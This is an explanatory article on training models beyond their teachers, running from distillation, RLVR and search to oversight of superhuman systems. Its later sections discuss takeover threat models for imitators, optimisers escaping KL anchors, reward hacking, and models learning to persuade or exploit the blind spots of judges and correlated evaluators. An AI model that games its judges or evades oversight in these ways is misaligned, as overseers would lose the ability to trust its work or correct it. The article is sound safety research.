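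Measuring $Q$ directly would require generating new answers for every possible token. AOPD estimates the weighted objective from the student's ordinary answers, using the final result and the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's for each token. After a success, training reinforces the tokens the student wrote, most strongly where the teacher also gives them high probability. After a failure, it makes those tokens less likely and the teacher's alternatives more likely.

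This target can keep improving after the student has caught up. In an idealised update of size $\eta$, the student's probabilities become proportional to

$$\pi(a)+\eta\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a)\,A(a).$$

Suppose the student already matches the original target in the three-answer example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Plain distillation would change nothing. The advantages are +0.4 for the correct answer and −0.6 for the others, so with $\eta=0.5$ the correct answer's probability rises to 0.72.

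AOPD reached 35.0% on AIME 2024 with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The better of two plain distillation runs reached 32.6%, and GRPO, which used the outcome checks without the teacher, reached 22.3%. On a harder competition set, plain distillation scored slightly higher than AOPD. Sabbaghi and colleagues list no scores for the teachers in their comparisons, so the experiments show a gain over plain distillation but don't show whether any student outperformed its teacher.

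The added information is whether each of the student's answers was correct. Improvement stops when all attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, because correctness then gives no basis for favouring one token over another. OPRD, from the previous section, has the same weakness.

### Can a verifier help a model solve new problems?

The reweighted target raises the success rate on every question that the anchor answers correctly only some of the time. A model that matched this target would outperform the original, or base, model at any number of attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that real trained models often fall behind their base models. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on verified answers in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions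 did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model's existing solutions more frequent but adds no new ones. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, improved results at every number of attempts.

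One reply is that a base model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a correct answer only if a judge model also accepted the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter trained model scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But lucky answers can't explain all of the base models' successes, because Yue and colleagues had checked the 25 hardest school-mathematics questions that a base model solved and found sound reasoning in at least one attempt on 24 of them.

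Another reply is statistical. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine public models at ordinary length limits. Only one met the paper's standard for a real crossover, and only narrowly. None met it after correction for multiple comparisons. The length limit itself could create or hide a crossover, because base models write longer answers and reach the limit more often.

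On 1,060 new competition problems with a generous limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no statistically significant loss. One of the smaller models beat the base model by 7.6 points with a single attempt but trailed it by 2.0 points with 128.

The losses came from a few problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one of the smaller models solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. Across the models with real crossovers, 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve accounted for the whole late deficit. On these problems, the trained models repeatedly gave the same wrong answer.

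#### Why training can lose solutions

Finite sampling is one reason solutions disappear. If a correct solution has a probability of one in a thousand, a group of eight attempts contains it less than 1% of the time. Training on other problems can make it even rarer before a verifier rewards it. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) kept the model close to its base on problems with too little evidence of success. This improved results for both single and multiple attempts.

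*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that some loss is unavoidable if a model uses the same mix of strategies for all problems and each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can. Suppose one strategy solves 70% of problems, another solves the remaining 30%, and the base model uses each half the time. The base model solves 50% of problems in one attempt and 99.9% in ten. A model that uses the first strategy 90% of the time solves 66% in one attempt but only about 90% in ten.

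A model that chooses its strategy to suit the problem can avoid this trade-off. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles either forwards or backwards, picking a direction at random. Reinforcement learning on longer puzzles then taught it to match the direction to the puzzle, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. Models taught only one direction levelled off at about 60% for one direction and 50% for the other. No new strategy appeared in any run.

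#### New combinations of old skills

A model can become able to solve problems that were previously out of reach without learning a new strategy. Success on a problem with several steps is roughly the product of the success rates of its steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which training raises accuracy on each step from 30% to 70%, so the chance of completing five steps rises from 0.24% to 16.8%. The paper's models trained only on single operations in invented algebraic systems and improved on chains of two to five operations. The correct chains had some probability from the start, so this result is compatible with the rule that a probability of zero stays at zero.

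Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, attribute much of the disagreement to the choice of training problems. They trained small models from scratch on problems with two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning never increased the share of these problems solved within 128 attempts. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised success within 128 attempts by up to 42 points on problems with more than ten operations. Training on much harder problems did not produce these gains.

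Other tests of combining skills gave conflicting results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that models trained on the Countdown number puzzle learned to solve larger puzzles and to build arithmetic expressions in forms absent from training. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both, and accuracy stayed near zero when a problem required a new kind of strategy.

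Most of these experiments used small models and short training runs. They show that verified training can extend what a model solves in practice, as long as the training includes problems the model already solves occasionally. For problems that no attempt solves, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for outside structure, such as a sequence of increasingly hard problems.

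### Search results as the target

A search can produce a better target from a model's own suggestions. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and applied it to the board game Hex. A network suggests moves, a tree search uses the suggestions to look ahead, and the network then learns to predict the moves the search selected. The improved network makes the next search stronger, so the target improves each round.

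In the three-answer example, a simple search draws two answers from the model and keeps a correct one if a verifier finds it. The untrained model is right 30% of the time, so the search is right $1-0.7^2=51\%$ of the time. If the model copies the search exactly and the process repeats, accuracy rises to 76% and then 94%. Each round uses only distribution matching, and the model never exceeds the target it is copying.

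AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), applied this idea to Go. For each position, its network gave a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$ and a prediction $v$ of the final result. The program then simulated 1,600 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network considered likely or that led to promising positions. The share of simulations that began with each move became the target $\pi_{\text{search}}$. With $z$ for the actual result of the game, and leaving out a term that keeps the network's parameters small, the loss was

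$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi_{\text{search}}(a)\log p(a).$$

The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal the search's. The first improves the predictions that guide later searches.

After three days of training against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days was rated 5,185 with search, but its network alone was rated 3,055. The network stayed far below its target, which was play with search, even as both improved. Silver and colleagues also trained a network to copy professional players. It predicted their moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but the program that used it played worse.

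The new information comes from the rules of Go, which let a program simulate every move exactly and determine who won. Improvement stops when searching no longer changes the network's choice. This can happen because the network plays perfectly, or because its evaluations of positions are so inaccurate that the search misses better moves. Most language tasks have no exact simulator. Iterated amplification, a safety proposal discussed in the next section, replaces the tree search with a person assisted by copies of the model.

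### Human-regularised play in Diplomacy

An agent anchored to human play can both imitate people and outperform them. Diplomacy is a board game for seven players who form and break alliances, so a good strategy depends on how the others play. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent for the full game without human data and found evidence that its strategy was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games.

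In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022), Jacob, Wu and colleagues started with a policy that imitated people and penalised the search for moving away from it. For a single decision, the resulting policy is again the anchor reweighted by reward. The anchor is the imitation policy, the reward is the estimated value of each action, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In chess and Go, the resulting policy played better than the imitation policy and predicted human moves more accurately. In Diplomacy without messages, it played much better and predicted human moves about as well. A likely reason is that people also look ahead, and a network trained only on their moves reproduces this imperfectly.

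Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then used the method to train an agent called Diplodocus through self-play, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). They entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third in a rating that accounted for opponents' strength.

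These agents combined records of human games with the results of simulated ones. Very high and very low values of $\lambda$ both limit the improvement. If $\lambda$ is very high, the agent only imitates, and if it is very low, the agent can develop conventions that human allies don't share.

### A copy of the model that sees the solution

A model can also serve as its own teacher if one copy receives extra information. In on-policy self-distillation, the student answers a question normally, and a second copy of the same model evaluates each token with a worked solution $y^*$ in its prompt. The target for the next token is

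$$\pi_{\text{target}}(a\mid h)=\pi(a\mid h,y^*).$$

The extra information can also be feedback on the student's attempt, such as the error message from a failed program. Hübotter and colleagues give the informed copy this kind of feedback in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026).

The student doesn't see the solution when it is tested, which limits what it can learn. Suppose two kinds of question look the same to the student, but the answer is A for one and B for the other. The informed copy is always right, but the student that best matches it across both kinds gives each answer half the time. The method can teach a student to use clues in the question, but on new questions it can't supply facts that the student can't work out from the question and its own knowledge.

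Sabbaghi and colleagues compared plain self-distillation with GRPO and with AOPD, using the informed copy as teacher. The table shows percent accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Student | Before | GRPO | Self-distillation | Self-distillation with AOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.7 | 22.3 | 15.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5 | 30.6 | 41.7 | 52.1 |

Plain self-distillation improved the larger model considerably but barely helped the smaller one. Adding outcome checks helped both. However, on 50 biology questions, AOPD lowered one 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36% to 32%, while plain self-distillation raised it to 44%.

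A solution is of little use to a model that can't follow it. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model's accuracy on 116 problems it did not solve reliably rose by 26.9 points when it was given worked solutions. On the 57 problems it had never solved, it was right only 17.5% of the time even with the solution.

The main experiments in *Correcting or Continuing?* used a teacher without access to solutions and restricted training to problems the student often failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even though the student moved closer to its teacher. The proposed explanation is that once the student has made a mistake, the teacher's probabilities describe how to continue from the mistake, not how to avoid it. In the one run that tested whether seeing reference solutions would help, imitating them lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 11.7 points, and further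 distillation only restored the original level.

The size of the effect is uncertain. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and three repetitions of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. The eight configurations share some models and problems, so eight declines are weaker evidence than eight independent experiments. The same training program raised a weaker model's accuracy on school mathematics from 43.6% to 48.2%.

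Distillation can improve a student even on problems its teacher answered incorrectly. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) distilled two teachers into a 1.5-billion-parameter student, using only problems that both teachers had answered incorrectly. A teacher of the student's own size, improved by reinforcement learning, raised the student's average by 6.1 points. A 7-billion-parameter teacher made by the same recipe as the student produced no gain. Training on problems that both teachers had solved gave similar results. In this experiment, what the teacher had gained from earlier outcome checks mattered more than whether it could solve the distillation problems.

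## What does this imply for supervising systems more capable than people?

A model trained only to imitate people should end up near the human level. That limits its usefulness but is also the main argument for its safety. To train a model past that level, people have to judge work they couldn't have produced, or rely on something that judges it for them. Experiments suggest people can do this to some extent, but less reliably as the gap in ability widens.

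### Copying a person

*Against mimicry*, an Arbital essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, discusses the simplest case, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The copycat would not plot to take over the world unless its user would. But this guarantee holds only if the copy is faithful, and a machine that surpasses people in some respects may be unable to match them in others.

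In Christiano's example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. The pile collapses the other 5%. A robot can fail just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to succeed. Because the person never stacks slowly, any policy that sometimes does has infinite reverse KL from the person's behaviour. A robot that always fails has a reverse KL of only log(1/0.05), or 3.0, so the closest policy by reverse KL fails every time. Forward KL doesn't favour a better policy, because it is infinite for every policy the robot can follow. The person wants slow, successful stacking but never demonstrates it.

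A second essay, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, proposes that the person do the task in a way that is easier for the machine to copy. An evaluator learns to tell the person and the machine apart. Each tries to be mistaken for the other, but the person always completes the task. In the stacking example, the person would learn to stack slowly. The machine can learn only what both can do in the same way, which may be less than either can do alone. For example, if one could only walk and the other only crawl, the machine would not learn to move at all.

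### Copying a person with assistants

Imitating a person can produce a more capable model if that person has help. *Capability Amplification* (Christiano, 2016) describes a person who answers questions by consulting copies of a model. In its example, the model can't answer directly whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. It can answer how much of each dissolves in a litre (360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar), so the person can ask for both figures and compare them.

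In iterated amplification, a new model learns to imitate a person assisted by copies of the previous model. The person then works with copies of the new model, so the target for imitation improves between rounds, as in expert iteration.

The target rises only if people can divide hard questions into easier ones and keep errors from accumulating. If an answer depends on three others, each independently right 90% of the time, it is right 73% of the time. An answer that depends on three such answers is right only 39% of the time, unless someone catches the mistakes.

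Some tasks may be impossible to divide. Christiano imagines a textbook on general relativity written by people who each work for one day and have never encountered calculus. None of them would have time to understand the theory, so they would have to write correct sentences about it with the understanding spread across many people. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that he sees no concrete version of the whole scheme that works, because fixing one difficulty seems to make others worse.

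In its first amplification experiments, OpenAI used an algorithm instead of a person to provide the training signal. The experiments therefore tested the training loop in a simple setting, but not whether people can provide that signal.

### The cap as a safety property

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation because of its limits. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Better training should make such behavior less likely, since it makes the system harder to distinguish from people.

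Critics reply that a good imitator might contain something more dangerous than the behaviour it imitates. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that human decisions come from planning, so a model that predicts them well probably contains a planner. Yudkowsky similarly argues that accurate prediction requires a subroutine that decides where to direct attention. If that subroutine pursues accuracy as a goal, it might seize resources to improve its predictions.

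Cohen and Hutter answer that the subroutine's choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation that produces the next prediction. The simplest account of their consequences includes only effects within that computation, so the subroutine would have no reason to think it could influence the outside world.

Christiano considers it possible, rather than likely, that a predictor would take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will later insert errors that serve their own ends. Cohen and Hutter respond that a simpler explanation accounts for the same data without the beings, and that a good predictor should prefer it.

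These replies make a takeover by a close imitator less plausible, but they do not cover ordinary human wrongdoing, such as fraud, which a faithful copy would reproduce. The historical argument is also weaker for amplification, because nobody has observed how thousands of fast copies of a person behave together.

### An imitator that asks for help

An imitator is least reliable in situations its demonstrator never faced. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that asks the demonstrator what to do when it is unsure. It keeps a set $\mathcal M$ of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

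$$\pi_{\text{cautious}}(a)=\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M}\nu(a).$$

If one model gives "left" and "right" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives each 0.5, the imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2. In a simulated travel agency, it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and the agency lost no clients.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that, with high probability, requests become rarer over time, and that events extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. But the guaranteed upper limit is much higher than the original probability. The proof also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models the imitator considers, an assumption they acknowledge is often unrealistic.

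### When an imitative anchor fails

Developers who want more than imitation can train a model on another reward while keeping it close to a model that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this may not restrain a capable optimiser, because the imitator only approximates the people it imitates.

Suppose trusted people never take some action, but an imitator trained on limited data gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The forward KL from the people to the imitator is only 0.001, so the imitator looks excellent by this measure. A policy that always takes the action has a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the people. A large enough reward would therefore outweigh the penalty for diverging from the imitator.

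Their main theorem extends this to an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours short ones. For any model $\nu$ of human behaviour, there is another model $\nu'$ that acts identically until some unprecedented event and pursues reward from then on. If describing $\nu'$ takes $\Delta$ extra bits, its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of $\nu$. No data from before the event can change this ratio, because both models predict the same behaviour until then. A policy that switches to pursuing reward after the event therefore has a divergence from the imitator of at most

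$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{imitator}})\le\Delta\log 2.$$

With $\Delta=20$, the limit is 13.9 for all the behaviour that follows, however long it lasts. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before remain possible.

The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, to simulate conversations between a teacher and a student. Cohen and colleagues trained the teacher with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and limited its total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 over 256 tokens. With the higher limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment classifier scored as neutral. Most of the divergence came from starting the silence, and continuing it added almost none. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original model's teaching in 85% of comparisons at the lower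 limit and 89% at the higher one.

The theorem concerns an idealised imitator, and silence is very different from evading human control. But the experiment shows that even a tight limit on total divergence can let a model behave in ways that people almost never would.

Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator as the anchor instead. If its set of models includes the true demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as from the demonstrator, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also applies to its divergence from the demonstrator. Nobody has a practical version yet, and Cohen and colleagues accept that such an anchor could limit superhuman performance.

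### Can people recognise better work than they can produce?

A ranking can take a learner past its demonstrators, but only if someone can recognise the better work. One proposed aid is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

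Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy changed little with a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer that could be true or false (51.3% before, 48.8% after). A weighted vote among several judges who had read a debate reached 65.3%. The study had 507 participants across five experiments, about 100 in each, so the evidence that debate improves accuracy is stronger than the evidence that a single judge does better than guessing after reading one.

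Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Other work finds that the best form of help depends on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), having two advisers work through their disagreement together beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but did worse than debate for the two stronger ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability. Success in all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger.

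Using such judgements as a reward is harder still, because the model then learns whatever persuades the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that accuracy plateaued below the level reached by training with verified answers. Convincing a judge of the truth appeared much harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) concludes that larger or more varied judges don't solve this when checking an answer is harder than producing a plausible one. It recommends that judges commit to their own answer before using the model's. This helps only if the judge can solve the problem, and people supervising a more capable system often couldn't.

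### Extrapolating human approval

Extrapolation needs no new judgements, but it depends on the direction of past improvement remaining right where nobody can check it. An invented example shows how that can fail. Before training on human approval, a model gives correct answers 50% of the time, obvious errors 40% and persuasive errors 10%. Afterwards the shares are 70%, 10% and 20%. Judges can't tell persuasive errors from correct answers, so they approve of both. The table applies the earlier formula for $\pi_\lambda$, with the model before training as the anchor.

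| Weight $\lambda$ | Correct | Persuasive error | Approved by judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| 1 (after training) | 70% | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 28% | 98% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 46% | 54% | nearly 100% |

Training improved the model, but extrapolating far enough makes it worse than it was before training, even as the judges' approval keeps rising. To choose a safe weight, the developer would need some correct labels for the answers that the judges get wrong.

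### Will a model copy human errors?

Weak-to-strong learning requires a student that doesn't reproduce its supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues say this may be harder with human supervisors than in their experiments. One reason is that they expect future models to be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human text. A model like that could easily learn to give the answer a mistaken person would give. The students in their experiments had no comparable training in imitating the small language models that supervised them.

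The second difference is that their students' pretraining data contained human work at the level the experiments tried to elicit. There may be no such examples of superhuman work. A model might gain superhuman abilities in other ways, but weak labels might be less effective at bringing them out. Both differences could mean that the published gains overstate what weak supervision would achieve with superhuman models. Burns and colleagues suggest testing the analogy by having children of about eight supervise the strongest models.

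People could also delegate supervision to other models, but those models may share the student's errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this by how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would predict:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{observed}}-c_{\text{expected}}}{1-c_{\text{expected}}}.$$

In the simplest version, agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure also accounts for the models' probabilities and whether they make the same mistake.

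AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves by this measure, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across 12 pairs of models, weak-to-strong training produced larger gains when the teacher and student differed more. Models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable. The models in the study are now old, so the size of these effects may have changed.

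Adding judges does not remove errors they share. If five independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right 94% of the time. But if all the judges are wrong on the same 10% of questions, the majority can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many judges there are. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of language models and notes that using different providers or architectures doesn't guarantee independent errors.

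### With and without a verifier

A verifier, where one exists, removes much of this difficulty. For example, a mathematician can ask an AI system to write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but they don't have to follow the proof to know it is correct.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks like this crisp, because success is verifiable and experts agree on what counts as correct. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and human judgement is systematically wrong on some of them. The paper's main example is deciding whether a body of research shows that a new AI system is safe. Outcome checks can't supply a better target for that judgement, because nobody can safely deploy a possibly dangerous system to see what it does.

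Training on human approval can also make the remaining errors harder to find. If reviewers can detect half of a model's 100 errors, and training removes 90% of those but none of the others, 55 errors remain, of which reviewers can detect only five. The model has improved, but a review that finds no errors is now weaker evidence that there are none.

Combining several tests doesn't necessarily help. Three independent tests that each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time would all miss it in one case in 1,000. If they share the flaw that causes the misses, all three would miss it in one case in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect such overlap to be common in AI-generated research, because the systems that produce it share weights, data and training methods. They also argue that debate and similar methods offer no good way to combine correlated evidence. In most sciences, later work exposes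 such mistakes, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.
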